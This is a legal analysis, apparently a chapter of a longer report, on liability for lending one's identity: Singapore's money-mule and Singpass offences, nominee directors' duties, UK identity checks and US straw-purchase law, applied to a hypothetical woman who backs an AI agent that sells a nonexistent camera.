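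If a cardholder is paid for lending her card, the payment may count against her. The Consumer Bankers Association describes a 2001 Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his credit card account. He couldn't claim that charges on it were unauthorised, even if neither he nor that person had made them, because he had benefited from the arrangement.

These rules do little to protect the buyer of the nonexistent camera. The buyer sent the $4,000 personally, so the payment was authorised, even though the listing was false. A buyer who paid by credit card could still dispute the charge because the camera never arrived.

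## Singapore's money mules and the crime of lending a digital identity

A customer who rents out her bank login may have to bear her own losses, but that doesn't help the people a stranger cheats through her account. Singapore treats this kind of lending as a crime. Since February 2024, its courts have been able to convict lenders who were merely careless. One of the new offences is specific to Singpass, the national digital identity that people use to deal with public agencies, open bank accounts and register companies.

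### Many suspects, few prosecutions

A money mule either gives criminals control of an account or moves money through it on their instructions. Teo (2023), in *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills (Opening Speech)*, explained to Parliament why the government wanted new offences. Between 2020 and 2022, scammers used more than 38,000 bank accounts to launder money from local victims. Police investigated more than 19,000 mules, but fewer than 250 were prosecuted. After a phishing scam involving the bank OCBC, in which 790 people lost S$13.7 million, police identified more than 120 suspected mules but could charge only nine with mule offences.

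Prosecutors had to show that a mule knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money was linked to crime. Most suspects denied this, claiming not to know who was giving them instructions or whose money they were moving. One man who had sold his Singpass login went to the police pretending to be a victim, and admitted the sale only after a long investigation.

The figures don't show how many guilty people escaped, because some of the 19,000 may have been innocent. In *On the Computer Misuse Act*, Lim, an opposition MP who supported the new laws, asked whether the other 98.7% of cases had all failed because intention was hard to prove. The government's closing speech gave no breakdown.

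### How careless a lender has to be

Singapore's *Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) (Amendment) Act* (2023) created offences of rash and negligent money laundering. A money mule is rash if they have suspicions but go ahead without asking more questions, and negligent if they miss warning signs that a reasonable person would have noticed. Teo's example of negligence is a man who answers an online advert and gives a stranger his online banking login for S$800. S$20,000 from a love scam victim passes through his account, and he says he suspected nothing.

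The same Act added section 55A, which covers people who become involved in an arrangement that helps someone keep criminal proceeds. It applies in any of four circumstances:

- The sum is out of proportion to the person's known income.
- She lets someone else use her payment account without taking reasonable steps to find out why.
- Money passes through her account, and she doesn't take reasonable steps to find out where it came from or where it is going.
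- She sends money to someone, or receives it from them, without taking reasonable steps to find out who and where they are.

Under section 55A, prosecutors don't have to prove what she knew or suspected. She has a defence if she can prove that she didn't know, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the arrangement involved criminal proceeds.

A second law deals with the login itself. Section 8A of Parliament of Singapore's *Computer Misuse (Amendment) Bill* (2023) applies to a Singpass user who discloses her password or access code, or provides another way to get access in her name. She commits an offence if she knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the purpose is for anyone to commit a crime or help with one. She can be guilty even if nobody carries out the crime and she had no particular crime in mind. Section 8B covers people who obtain or pass on someone else's Singpass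 credentials.

All these offences took effect on 8 February 2024, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Amendments to the Computer Misuse Act* (2024). The table compares them with the older offence of knowing laundering. The starting sentences come from the Sentencing Advisory Panel's *Guidelines for Scams-Related Offences*, published in August 2024, and apply to a first-time offender convicted after trial. They assume the lender did not act for gain.

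| Offence | What the lender knew or should have known | Maximum penalty | Starting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing laundering | Knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that she was helping someone keep criminal proceeds | 10 years and S$500,000 | 18 months |
| Rash laundering | Had suspicions and carried on | 5 years and S$250,000 | 12 months |
| Negligent laundering | Missed obvious warning signs | 3 years and S$150,000 | 6 months |
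| Lending an account without checking why (section 55A) | Nothing for prosecutors to prove, but she has a defence if she had no reason to believe crime was involved | 3 years and S$50,000 | 6 months |
| Disclosing one's own Singpass credentials (section 8A) | Knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the purpose was criminal | 3 years and S$10,000 | 6 months |

The guidelines don't bind judges, but they recommend prison as the norm, even for offences where a fine is possible.

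### When a court presumes a criminal purpose

Section 8A would be almost as hard to enforce as the old law if prosecutors always had to prove what a Singpass user had reason to believe. So a court presumes that she had reasonable grounds to believe the purpose was criminal if one of these things is true:

1. She disclosed the credentials for any gain.
2. She knew that the disclosure was likely to cause someone wrongful loss.
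3. She didn't take reasonable steps to find out the identity and physical location of the person receiving them.

She then has to prove otherwise. The gain can be lawful or go to someone else, and nobody has to actually receive it. In an example from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments to the Computer Misuse Act* (2023), a stranger on Telegram offers a man a chance to enter a lucky draw in exchange for his Singpass password. The man may be liable if he hands it over without finding out who or where the stranger is.

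Payment is quite good evidence that something is wrong, because honest businesses rarely need to rent a stranger's identity. Failing to ask for an address is much weaker evidence. People often share passwords carelessly, and most probably never think about where the recipient lives.

One MP worried that the presumption conflicted with the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty. Teo (2023), in *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills (Wrap Up Speech)*, replied that the prosecution still bore the overall burden of proving the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution does have to prove the disclosure to that standard, but a lender will often admit the disclosure and dispute only what she had reason to believe, and the presumption shifts the burden on that point to her.

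### Relatives who help and people who are tricked

The government said it did not want to punish older people who need relatives to help them use Singpass. Section 8A makes an exception for a user who had reasonable grounds to believe that her login would be used for a lawful transaction in her own name. A grandmother who gives her grandson her password so that he can book her a medical appointment would easily qualify. She knows who he is and where he lives, and she isn't doing it for money.

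People who fall for a trick have less explicit protection. According to the notes to the bill, disclosure has to be intentional, so a woman is not guilty if a thief steals her diary and finds her password in it. But someone who types her password into a fake government website does so intentionally, and probably hasn't checked who runs the site. She would have to rely on the lawful-transaction exception. Teo told MPs that the police would consider credible evidence of a trick, and that prosecutors would ask whether a case was in the public interest even if they had enough evidence to bring it.

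### Prison for lending a login

Police began announcing large groups of defendants in autumn 2024. The Singapore Police Force's *At Least 74 Persons Charged Under New CDSA And CMA Laws* covers people aged 18 to 59 who appeared in court between 9 September and 1 November. It also describes a man who accepted S$2,400 in "fast cash" to let an unknown person control his Singpass account. That person opened two bank accounts in his name. The accounts received more than S$337,000, including at least S$114,000 from 21 scam victims. The man went to prison for eight months and had to give up the S$2,400.

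By March 2025, prosecutors had charged 230 mules under the new sentencing guidelines, and every adult among them had received a prison sentence, according to The Star's *More than 230 money mules charged under new Singapore sentencing guidelines* (2025).

Prosecutors still use older law in some Singpass cases. In July 2025 they charged a 52-year-old man with disclosing his credentials for money, as the Singapore Police Force's *Man Charged For Offence Under Computer Misuse Act* reports. Someone had allegedly used the credentials to set up two companies, whose bank accounts received roughly US$1 million and £815,850 from foreign victims of email fraud. These events dated from 2022, and prosecutors charged him under an older section of the Act.

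A more recent case closely resembles what Dana does in version B. *Jail for man who sold Kpods and let stranger use his Singpass* (Tan, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old who met someone called "Jay La" in a Telegram group named "fastcash". Jay La promised him S$500 a month to scan QR codes with his Singpass app, and the man scanned them without knowing what he was approving. Jay La registered two businesses in his name and used them to get work passes for 16 foreigners he had never met. In November 2026 a judge sentenced the man to eight months and three weeks in prison. He had admitted two work-pass offences and one charge of possessing cash from drug dealing, so the sentence wasn't only for lending his identity.

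Since 30 December 2025, courts have also been able to order up to 12 strokes of the cane for some mules and Singpass lenders. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2025) explains that a lender can face caning even if she didn't know about a scam. This applies if someone used the credential in a scam, she had reasonable grounds to believe it would be used for some crime, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its use in a scam. Sim (2025), in *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill*, told Parliament that it would be up to a Singpass lender to prove that she had taken such steps. (Singapore doesn't cane women, so Dana would face only prison and a fine.)

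The first mule sentenced to caning carried cash rather than lending an account. The Singapore Police Force's *First Money Mule To Be Caned For Involvement In Investment Scam* (2026) describes a 23-year-old Malaysian who collected about S$8,200 in cash from an elderly victim and handed it to a man he didn't know. On 29 April 2026 a court sentenced him to seven months in prison and one stroke of the cane.

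### Has it reduced scams?

Teo said the aim was to have far fewer mules, not more prosecutions. Reported scam cases fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell from S$1.124 billion to S$913.1 million, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The decline continued in the first half of 2026. Compared with a year earlier, scam cases fell from 19,644 to 16,821 and losses from S$500.2 million to S$410.6 million, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026).

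Scam cases began to fall soon after courts started sending lenders to prison in large numbers, which is encouraging for supporters of the new laws. But these figures count scams, not mules, and the authorities were taking many other measures at the same time. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits measures including improvements to a system for disrupting scams and orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams. Losses in 2025 were still well above the S$660 million lost in 2022, before the new offences existed.

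Some criminals may have switched to methods that don't need a lent account. The Singapore Police Force's *One Malaysian Woman To Be Charged For Her Suspected Involvement In Scam* (April 2026) noted a growing number of Malaysians travelling to Singapore to collect cash, gold and valuables from victims. If accounts have become harder to rent, the laws are probably having some effect, but victims who hand their valuables to couriers still lose them.

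### Who goes to prison

The main objection to these laws is that they punish the people who are easiest to catch. The organiser of a scam may be abroad and known only by a username, while the lender's name is on the account. Lenders are often short of money, and some are easy to manipulate. Lim told Parliament about a constituent whose account the police had frozen over suspicious transfers. The woman seemed confused and couldn't explain what had happened. Lim asked how the authorities would treat such a person under section 55A, since its defence requires people to make a reasoned judgement about where money comes from.

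Teo answered that the police would take mental capacity into account, but she also argued that leniency harms victims. In a 2021 case, two mules, one aged 19, helped launder S$1 million belonging to scam victims. She said that for every mule there are usually many more victims who will never recover their money.

Later cases suggest that official discretion doesn't protect everyone who has been deceived. AsiaOne's *Woman, 70, jailed for acting as money mule for online 'boyfriend'* (2026) describes a woman who believed she was dating an oil rig engineer. She received S$38,100 for him, at least S$2,000 of it from a love scam, and used it to buy Bitcoin. She got ten weeks in prison for failing to check where the money came from. She had been involved in an earlier love scam, so she had more reason than most to be suspicious. In CNA's *'Highly gullible' woman acted as money mule; court rejects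 mental condition arguments* (2026), a psychiatric report found that the defendant had below-average intelligence, struggled to understand money laundering and believed the scammers were her friends.

The sentencing guidelines also give no credit for financial need except in the most extreme circumstances. Since October 2025, the authorities have been able to restrict mules' banking services and stop them from getting new phone lines, even without a conviction. FX News Group's *Singaporean authorities to restrict access to financial and telecom services* explains that these restrictions can also apply to people still under investigation if the police think they may help with more scams.

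Courts sometimes punish organisers too. The Straits Times' *Jail term upped for man who financed syndicate* reports that in 2026 the High Court increased the sentence of a man who financed a business selling anonymous chat accounts to scammers. In October 2026 a court jailed a Malaysian who had worked for an international syndicate and accessed 17 Singapore bank accounts, through which nearly S$4 million had flowed. His sentence was eight months, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian gets jail over accessing Singapore bank accounts for syndicate* (2026), the same as for the man who lent his Singpass for S$2,400. The charges were different, but it is hard to believe that the lender was equally to blame.

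The case for punishing people who take money for their credentials is still reasonable. Singapore's courts have jurisdiction over section 8B offences committed abroad, but Teo acknowledged that it is difficult to enforce the law there. A lender at home is often the only person the police can reach before the next fraud. AI agents could strengthen this argument, since one operator abroad can run many of them at once but still needs a real person for each verified identity. The argument is much weaker for a lonely person who is paid nothing and believes she is helping a partner, because a long prison sentence is unlikely to deter someone who doesn't realise she is dealing with a criminal.

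### If Dana rents out her Singpass

Suppose Dana lives in Singapore and the marketplace lets sellers log in with Singpass. In version B, she gives a stranger her password for a monthly fee and approves his login on her phone. His agent then offers the nonexistent camera for sale.

She is in serious legal trouble even though she didn't know about the fraud. The fee alone triggers the presumption under section 8A, and she probably can't say where the stranger lives, which also counts against her. To rebut the presumption, she would have to show that she had no reasonable grounds to believe he wanted the login for a crime. Saying he told her it was for his online shop may not be enough, because that doesn't explain why he couldn't open the shop in his own name.

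The guidelines give the example of a man who discloses his Singpass credentials for S$500, which the recipient uses to open a bank account that handles very little money. The suggested sentence is nine months in prison if he is convicted at trial, or around six if he pleads guilty early, plus a S$500 fine to take away his profit. Dana could expect a similar sentence. If the stranger also uses her bank account to receive the buyer's $4,000, she may be guilty of negligent laundering or an offence under section 55A.

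Dana's sentence could be longer if the agent takes in a lot of money. The guidelines recommend an increase of at least 25% once S$100,000 has passed through a lent account, even if the lender didn't know, partly because an account holder can take back control at any time. That reasoning is fair if the money arrives over several months, but an agent could sell 25 nonexistent cameras in an afternoon, before Dana has any reason to check.

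Section 8A covers only Singpass, so it would not apply if Dana rented out an ordinary marketplace password or a World ID. Prosecutors would then have to use the laundering offences, if she had helped the stranger keep the money, or another offence that may be harder to prove. People could therefore trade World IDs in almost the same way as Singpass logins, with a much smaller risk of conviction.

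### The identity and physical location of an agent

The presumption about identity and location refers to "the person" who receives the credential. An AI agent isn't a person, so what Dana has to find out depends on who is behind the agent.

If Dana gives her password to an agent that runs on a company's servers, the company is the obvious recipient, since "person" in Singapore's statutes normally includes companies. She can probably find its name and registered office in a few minutes. She shouldn't also need to find the data centre, because the rule is presumably meant to ensure that she is dealing with someone the police could trace, and the location of servers in another country would help little with that.

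If she runs a freely downloadable model on her own laptop, she may not have disclosed the password to anybody. The presumption about the recipient's identity and location then wouldn't make sense, because there would be no recipient.

The case is harder when the agent belongs to a stranger. If a chatbot on Telegram offers Dana S$500 for her login and she types it into the chat, she may never communicate with a human. Prosecutors don't have to identify a specific recipient if she disclosed the password intending another person to be able to access it. Dana is unlikely to escape liability by saying she thought only software would read it, because she was paid, and payment triggers the presumption even if nobody can identify who received the password.

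The chatbot could also make it harder to decide which steps are reasonable. If Dana asks for identification, an operator can have the agent send a convincing fake passport photo and a real address. A court would have to decide whether she should have noticed the forgery. The law requires only reasonable steps, so a lender who made a serious effort to check could avoid this presumption even if the stranger remained anonymous. She would still face the presumption based on payment.

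### When no human intended an offence

In version A, Dana gives her own agent her Singpass login to sell some furniture, and the agent offers a camera that doesn't exist. On a literal reading, the presumption applies to her too. She disclosed the login for gain, because she wanted to make money from her furniture, and it doesn't matter that the gain was lawful. But she should be able to rebut the presumption easily, because she wanted the agent to carry out lawful sales in her name, which the exception covers.

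The laundering offences probably don't apply either, because they require benefits from criminal conduct. Parliament of Singapore's *Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act 1992* (1992) defines criminal conduct as doing, or being concerned in, an act that constitutes a serious offence. Cheating requires someone to act dishonestly or fraudulently. If no human knew that the listing was false, the $4,000 may not be the proceeds of a crime, however careless Dana was. That could change if she learns where the money came from and decides to keep it.

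So Singapore's move from knowledge to negligence only partly closes the gap that the Law Commission identified in its example of a company whose AI system misleads investors. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the lender knew about the crime, but there must still be a crime. A person who negligently gives an agent too much freedom has not done what these offences were designed to punish.

If someone else runs the agent, a court could convict the lender even though the operator has done nothing criminal. Suppose Dana rents her Singpass to a man who honestly wants to sell second-hand cameras, and his agent also lists one that doesn't exist. He obtained her login for a lawful purpose, so he has a defence under section 8B. Dana may still be guilty under section 8A, which doesn't require anyone to commit the intended crime. If she took his money without asking questions, she would have to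 prove that she had no reasonable grounds to believe he was planning a crime. Prosecutors might well decide not to bring such a case, but the wording seems to allow it.

### What the buyer gets

None of these offences gives the buyer a direct way to recover $4,000. The man who lent his Singpass for S$2,400 forfeited that sum to the state, not to the 21 scam victims. Judges can consider restitution when they sentence lenders, which gives lenders some reason to repay the victims if they can afford it.

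Singapore's civil law is less developed. In *Report on Digital Identities and Legal Transactions*, written for the Singapore Academy of Law's law reform committee, Sng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found little or no legislation on who should bear losses when someone uses a digital identity without its owner's authority. If both the owner and the party who relied on the identity did their best, Sng and colleagues would make the owner bear the loss, provided that insurance is available to compensate her.

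That would matter most in version C, where a thief uses Dana's Singpass and she has committed no crime. In a similar case, German judges ruled that the bidder on the bar furnishings had no claim against the account holder. Under the Singapore proposal, the buyer could recover the money from Dana, and she could claim on the insurance. This seems fairer to both of them, but somebody would have to pay the premiums, and insurers would need a way to tell a theft from a secret rental.

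## Nominee directors: the named person who does not run the company

Anyone can look up a company's directors on a public register, but the people named there may have little to do with the business. A nominee director formally holds the post on someone else's behalf, usually for a fee, while that person runs the company. The arrangement is much like Dana's in version B, where the nominee is the lender and the person in charge is the operator. The difference is that the nominee has a duty under company law to monitor the operator.

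Many nominees provide a legal, routine service. Singapore requires every company to have a director who ordinarily lives there, so a foreign owner who knows nobody in the country has to hire one. In one Singapore case the fee was S$2,000 a year. Other owners use a nominee to keep their own names off the register, sometimes for privacy and sometimes to avoid creditors or the police.

### What a director can leave to others

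A nominee owes the same duties as any other director. In English law these include promoting the company's success and using reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director may delegate tasks to other people, but she keeps the duty to supervise them, which lawyers call non-delegable.

The leading English authority is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Griffiths* (1997), better known as *Re Westmid Packing*. Two directors had let a third, Griffiths, dominate the company, and argued that he alone should take the blame. Lord Woolf accepted that directors often have to divide the work, but said "total abrogation of responsibility" is not permissible.

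A nominee can therefore be held liable for doing nothing. Irwin Mitchell's *The implications for directors' duties of the High Court's decision* (2025) discusses *Stacks Living v Shergill*, which confirmed that a director in name only can be liable for letting an insolvent company keep trading. Courts can excuse directors who acted honestly and reasonably, but the law firm explains that complete inactivity is by definition unreasonable.

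This doesn't make a nominee liable for everything the person in charge does. The barrister Lewis points out in *When doing nothing is not enough* (2023) that directors' "collective responsibility" rests on each director's individual duties. A claimant has to show what the nominee should have done, and the nominee may be able to reply that the loss would have happened anyway.

### Reaching the person in charge

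Someone who acts as a director without being formally appointed is a *de facto director*, and can owe a director's duties too. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, she must take on responsibilities that only a director could perform, not a manager below board level. Courts judge this objectively, so it doesn't help her that she honestly thought she was a consultant. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, gives examples such as being the only signatory for the company's bank account. In *Re Mumtaz Properties* (summarised in the New Law Journal, 2011), the Court of Appeal said that judges must consider all the relevant factors, and that liability falls on people who were in a position to protect the company's creditors.

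A *shadow director* is a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. The legal scholar Witney considers this test quite hard to meet, because it isn't enough that the directors ask for someone's advice.

One person can be both a shadow director and a de facto director. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants* reports an August 2026 judgment about a property company whose registered director signed what he was given and managed the building work. Another man decided which creditors to pay, instructed the solicitors and took money out through a consultancy in his wife's name. The judge found that the second man was a shadow director, because the registered director habitually followed his instructions, and a de facto director, because he was at the centre of the company's affairs. The damages included more than £900,000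 for debts that built up while he kept the insolvent company trading.

People who run a company through a corporate director may avoid a director's liability. In the UK Supreme Court case *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), Mr Holland and his wife had set up 42 companies. All 42 had the same company as their only director, and Mr Holland was a director of that company. Accounting software calculated each dividend, generated minutes of a directors' meeting and added a copy of his signature. The payments had no other authorisation. The 42 companies collapsed owing about £3.5 million in tax. The judges held, by three votes to two, that Mr Holland was not a de facto director of the 42 companies because he had acted only as a director of their corporate director.

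UK law now requires every company to have at least one human director. A nominee who approves whatever an AI agent proposes would satisfy that rule. The agent can't be a shadow director, because only a person can be one, so if no human is directing the agent, the nominee may be the only person who can be held responsible. The same problem could arise with A-corps, the companies proposed for AI agents.

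### The accountant and the car-parts company

*Abdul Ghani bin Tahir v Public Prosecutor* (High Court of Singapore, 2017) was the first case in which Singapore imprisoned a director because his neglect had allowed a company to launder money. Abdul Ghani, a chartered accountant, set up companies for clients and served as resident director for those who lived abroad. In 2011 he agreed to set up four companies for foreigners introduced by a Romanian contact, Nadia Monica.

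One of them, World Eastern, was supposed to sell car parts. Its owner and only other director was a man called Sima. Abdul Ghani joined the board without having met or spoken to him. The company's records included minutes of a meeting between the two men that Abdul Ghani had not attended. In January 2012 he opened a bank account with Sima as the sole signatory, then sent the cheque book and internet banking token to an address in Romania. After that he mostly scanned letters and bank statements and emailed them to Nadia.

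One bank had already refused to open accounts for two of Nadia's other companies after checking their directors. On 2 February, while World Eastern's account was still unused, an investigator interviewed Abdul Ghani about suspected money laundering at one of those companies, Kassar.

Between 11 April and 25 May, six victims of deception paid a total of US$321,954.51 into World Eastern's account. Each time, somebody sent money out within three days. The bank issued seven notices asking for payments to be returned, and Abdul Ghani forwarded them to Nadia, who never replied.

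Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he had moved the money or known about the thefts. They used a rule that makes a company's officer guilty of its laundering offence if the offence is "attributable to any neglect" by that officer. He faced six charges under this rule, one for each transfer out of the account, and a seventh under the Companies Act for failing to use reasonable diligence as a director. Singapore has since created an offence of negligent money laundering for individuals.

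Abdul Ghani argued in his defence that he had been hired only to satisfy the residence rule. He had no control over the bank account, and most of the notices reached him after the money had gone.

On appeal, Justice Chan held that neglect has three elements: the officer knew, or ought to have known, facts that called for action; the action was within the functions of his post; and he failed to take it. The further he was from the events, the stronger the evidence must be.

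The judge accepted that a non-executive director needn't watch the company constantly, and that a resident nominee can usually leave commercial decisions to others. But no contract could fully release Abdul Ghani from supervising it. The Kassar investigation and the other warnings should have made him ask what World Eastern was doing. Even without access to the bank account, he could have emailed Nadia and Sima and insisted on answers, applied to close the company down, or gone to the authorities.

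Prosecutors also had to connect his neglect to the offences. Justice Chan held that any degree of connection was enough, so prosecutors only had to show that the transfers *might* not have happened if he had acted. A police report in February could have led the authorities to freeze the account before the first theft.

This test favours prosecutors. Abdul Ghani testified that in February he had asked the investigator what to do if his other companies were involved. The judge treated the question as evidence of his suspicion. It also suggests that the authorities had some warning and didn't freeze the account, which makes it less certain that a formal report would have changed anything.

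Abdul Ghani lost his appeal against conviction, but his prison sentence was reduced from almost 27 months to 12, with a fine of S$50,000. He was also banned from serving as a director for five years. The reduction depended partly on what he knew at each stage. For the first three transfers he was only negligent, and the judge thought a fine was the right starting point. On 30 April he learned from the fourth notice that the sender was alleging fraud, and from that point he was reckless, which justified prison.

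### A business that depended on not looking

The High Court of Singapore's *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) concerned another accountant who did the same thing on a much larger scale. Zheng had set up or become a director of 384 companies, mainly for foreign clients who paid between S$1,000 and S$1,400 a year. When the work became too much, he recruited an unemployed man named Er, who at first received S$50 a year for each company. Zheng told Er that he only had to sign documents and help open bank accounts. Er became a director of 186 companies, and criminals used one of them to move more than US$2 million in stolen money.

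The trial judge relied on *Abdul Ghani* and fined Zheng S$8,500 for his own lack of diligence and for helping Er to neglect his duties. The appeal judges replaced the fine with ten months in prison. They thought this was more than negligence, because Zheng had intended from the start not to supervise the companies. The main harm was that he had provided structures "ripe and ready for abuse by others", and the amount that criminals later moved through them was largely outside his control. Professional nominees who work this way should now expect prison unless they can explain why they deserve a lighter sentence.

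This prevents a nominee from protecting himself by taking on so many companies that he knows nothing about any of them. It also puts more of the punishment on the person who recruits fronts. Er was fined S$4,000, while Zheng's longer sentence, seven months, was for the charge involving Er. The judges considered Zheng far more to blame, partly because he had exploited Er's ignorance. Singapore's money-mule laws would benefit from more of this approach.

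### A verified director can still be a front

Both Singapore accountants used their real names, whereas identity checks are aimed at people who register companies under false or stolen names.

UK company directors have had to verify their identities since 18 November 2025. They do this online or through an authorised firm, and nobody can set up a new company until its directors have done so. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), a year later around 90% of live companies had complied and the registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments. The process also led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data.

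Enforcement has begun with people who did not verify their identity. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September, and *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions* (Young, 2026) reports that they ended in fines. By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual statement, and another 11.4% were moving towards compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026).

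These figures show that the register is becoming more accurate, which should help anyone trying to find a director, but not how many of the verified directors run their companies. The government announcement *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* describes Neville Taylor, whom a firm paid to replace the directors of 12 companies that had stopped trading. He made little or no attempt to find out about their affairs or secure their records, and more than £7.6 million in assets could not be accounted for. An identity check would have confirmed who Taylor was, but not whether he was running the companies.

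### Naming owners and licensing suppliers

Some governments therefore also require companies to name the people who own or control them. In the UK, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these people include anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove directors, and people who influence key decisions without formally owning anything. They have to verify their identities too.

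The definition would cover most people who hide behind a nominee, provided somebody reports them. But a person willing to lend their name as a director may also lend it as an owner, as in the *Cavendish* case, where the registered director also held the company's shares as a nominee. Even an accurate register may not help a victim much. Sima appeared openly as World Eastern's owner, but he had left Singapore before the thefts and never returned.

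There is little evidence yet that the UK's checks on owners have reduced crime. Companies House has found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control, so the checks are catching errors. The government also cites an estimate that the greater transparency of a fully verified register would be worth an extra £210 million to £400 million a year to people who use the information, but this forecast does not measure fraud prevented. Opening registers to the public also reduces owners' privacy, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave everyone access.

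Singapore regulates the businesses that supply nominees. Under its Corporate Service Providers Act 2024, in force since June 2025, people may not serve as nominee directors by way of business unless a registered firm arranged the appointment. The firm must satisfy itself that the nominee is fit and proper. A companion law requires companies to tell the registrar which directors are nominees and whom they represent.

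These rules might have kept Er off 186 boards, since he didn't know what a director was supposed to do. Zheng would have been harder to exclude, because he was a qualified accountant who understood the duties and ignored them. It is too early to say whether the rules have reduced abuse, because cases can take years to reach court, and Zheng's offences, for example, dated from 2020.

### If Dana is the director

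Suppose a company makes the camera sale. In version A, Dana owns the company and is its only director, and its AI agent invents the listing. The company owes the buyer a refund. If it has no money left, the buyer can't simply sue Dana for poor supervision, because she owes that duty to the company. A liquidator, who takes over an insolvent company to pay its creditors, could bring the claim.

Like the money-mule offences, Singapore's neglect rule probably wouldn't apply, because there may have been no crime. The duty of diligence doesn't depend on another crime, so Dana could breach it by leaving the agent to trade for months without checking its sales. Missing a problem for one afternoon probably wouldn't be enough.

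In version B, a stranger pays Dana to be the named director and uses the company's agent to cheat the buyer. The stranger is probably a de facto director, but somebody still has to find him. His knowledge can count as the company's, so the company has committed an offence. Whether Dana shares the guilt under *Abdul Ghani* depends on what should have alerted her. If the fraud was over before anyone complained, there may have been nothing to alert her. *Zheng Jia* is a greater risk to her, because a director who accepts the post with no intention of supervising is already in breach. If this was her only company, she could reasonably hope for a fine like Er's.

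If Dana lends the stranger her marketplace login or approves his wallet with her World ID, she doesn't become a director, so none of these duties apply.

### Supervising one agent, or fifty

Legislators could give people who back an agent with their identity a similar duty. Based on the Singapore cases, Dana would have to do four things:

1. Before lending her name, find out who will operate the agent and what it is for.
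2. Keep her own access to its records and the power to disconnect it. Abdul Ghani gave up most of his practical control when he posted the banking token to Romania.
3. Look at the records often enough to notice when something doesn't fit. One warning sign at World Eastern was a payment from a car-parts business to a food company.
4. Ask about anything suspicious, and disconnect the agent and report it if the answer isn't convincing. Forwarding complaints to the operator would not be enough.

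She would have to notice signs of illegality, but she wouldn't have to guarantee that the agent behaves well. She could let the operator choose what to sell and at what price, just as a nominee can leave ordinary business decisions to others.

If she backed fifty agents, she would owe this duty for each of them. A warning about one would also be a warning about the others with the same operator, as the Kassar investigation should have prompted Abdul Ghani to look at World Eastern. If she charged for backing them, the size of her business would count against her.

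One objection is that nobody can watch every action. If Dana's 50 agents each take 200 actions a day and she spends ten seconds checking each action, checking all 10,000 would take her nearly 28 hours. She would soon start approving actions without reading them, and a duty that everyone breaks would let prosecutors charge almost any backer they chose.

But Dana doesn't have to back fifty agents. A person who can supervise only three can back three and turn down the rest. Nobody forced Zheng to become a director of hundreds of companies, and the judges in his case had no sympathy for a business that could grow only because he ignored his duties.

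The duty also wouldn't require Dana to read everything. *Westmid* allows delegation, so she could use software to flag unusual sales, as long as she reads its warnings and acts on them. Abdul Ghani had more than two months between his interview and the first stolen deposit. An agent works much faster, so Dana would need to set limits beforehand, such as requiring her approval for any listing above $500.

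Such a duty would discourage some harmless arrangements, such as a woman backing an agent for her elderly father. Legislators could reduce that problem by expecting less of an unpaid relative than of someone who rents out her name, just as judges already expect more of experienced directors. An exception for someone who backs strangers' agents for money would be hard to justify, since she is paid to vouch for them.

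AgentKit would also have to change before Dana could comply, because its proof doesn't record what an agent does. If a stranger runs the agent, Dana would need a copy of its activity log, and the stranger would have to agree to let her read it.

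## Passing the check for someone else: straw gun buyers and fronts for remote workers

A nominee director can be liable for failing to supervise the person who runs the company, and a court may have to go through years of records to decide whether she did enough. American gun law takes the simpler approach of asking buyers, at the identity check, whether they are acting for themselves, and punishing those who lie. Prosecutors have also used general fraud law against Americans who passed hiring checks so that workers abroad could do the job.

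### A pistol for an uncle

A straw buyer buys something in their own name for someone else while claiming the purchase is for themselves. The leading case on guns is the Supreme Court's *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. Alvarez sent him a cheque for $400. Two days later Abramski went to a licensed dealer, filled in Form 4473, the federal form for gun sales, and passed the background check.

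Abramski had to state on the form whether he was the "actual transferee/buyer". The form had a warning that he was not if he was acquiring the gun for someone else. The instructions included an example much like his own case, in which Mr Smith gives Mr Jones the money to buy him a gun and Mr Jones has to answer no. Abramski answered yes, and federal agents learned of this only because they later searched his home over a different crime and found a receipt from his uncle.

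Alvarez could lawfully own a gun, and Abramski had given him this one at a licensed dealership in compliance with state law. Prosecutors still charged Abramski with two offences. The first is knowingly making a false statement that is meant or likely to deceive a dealer about a fact "material to the lawfulness of the sale". The second is making a false statement about information that dealers must keep in their records, whether or not it is material. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal, and the judge sentenced him to five years' probation.

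### Why five justices upheld the conviction

Federal law requires a dealer to identify the "person" buying the gun, run a background check on that person and keep a record of the sale. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, held that this person is the one who is really getting the gun, not whoever stands at the counter. Otherwise the dealer would check the wrong person, and the record of the sale would be little help to the police. In an earlier case, a straw buyer bought military-style rifles for someone known only as "El Mano", and the rifles were later found among Mexican gang members.

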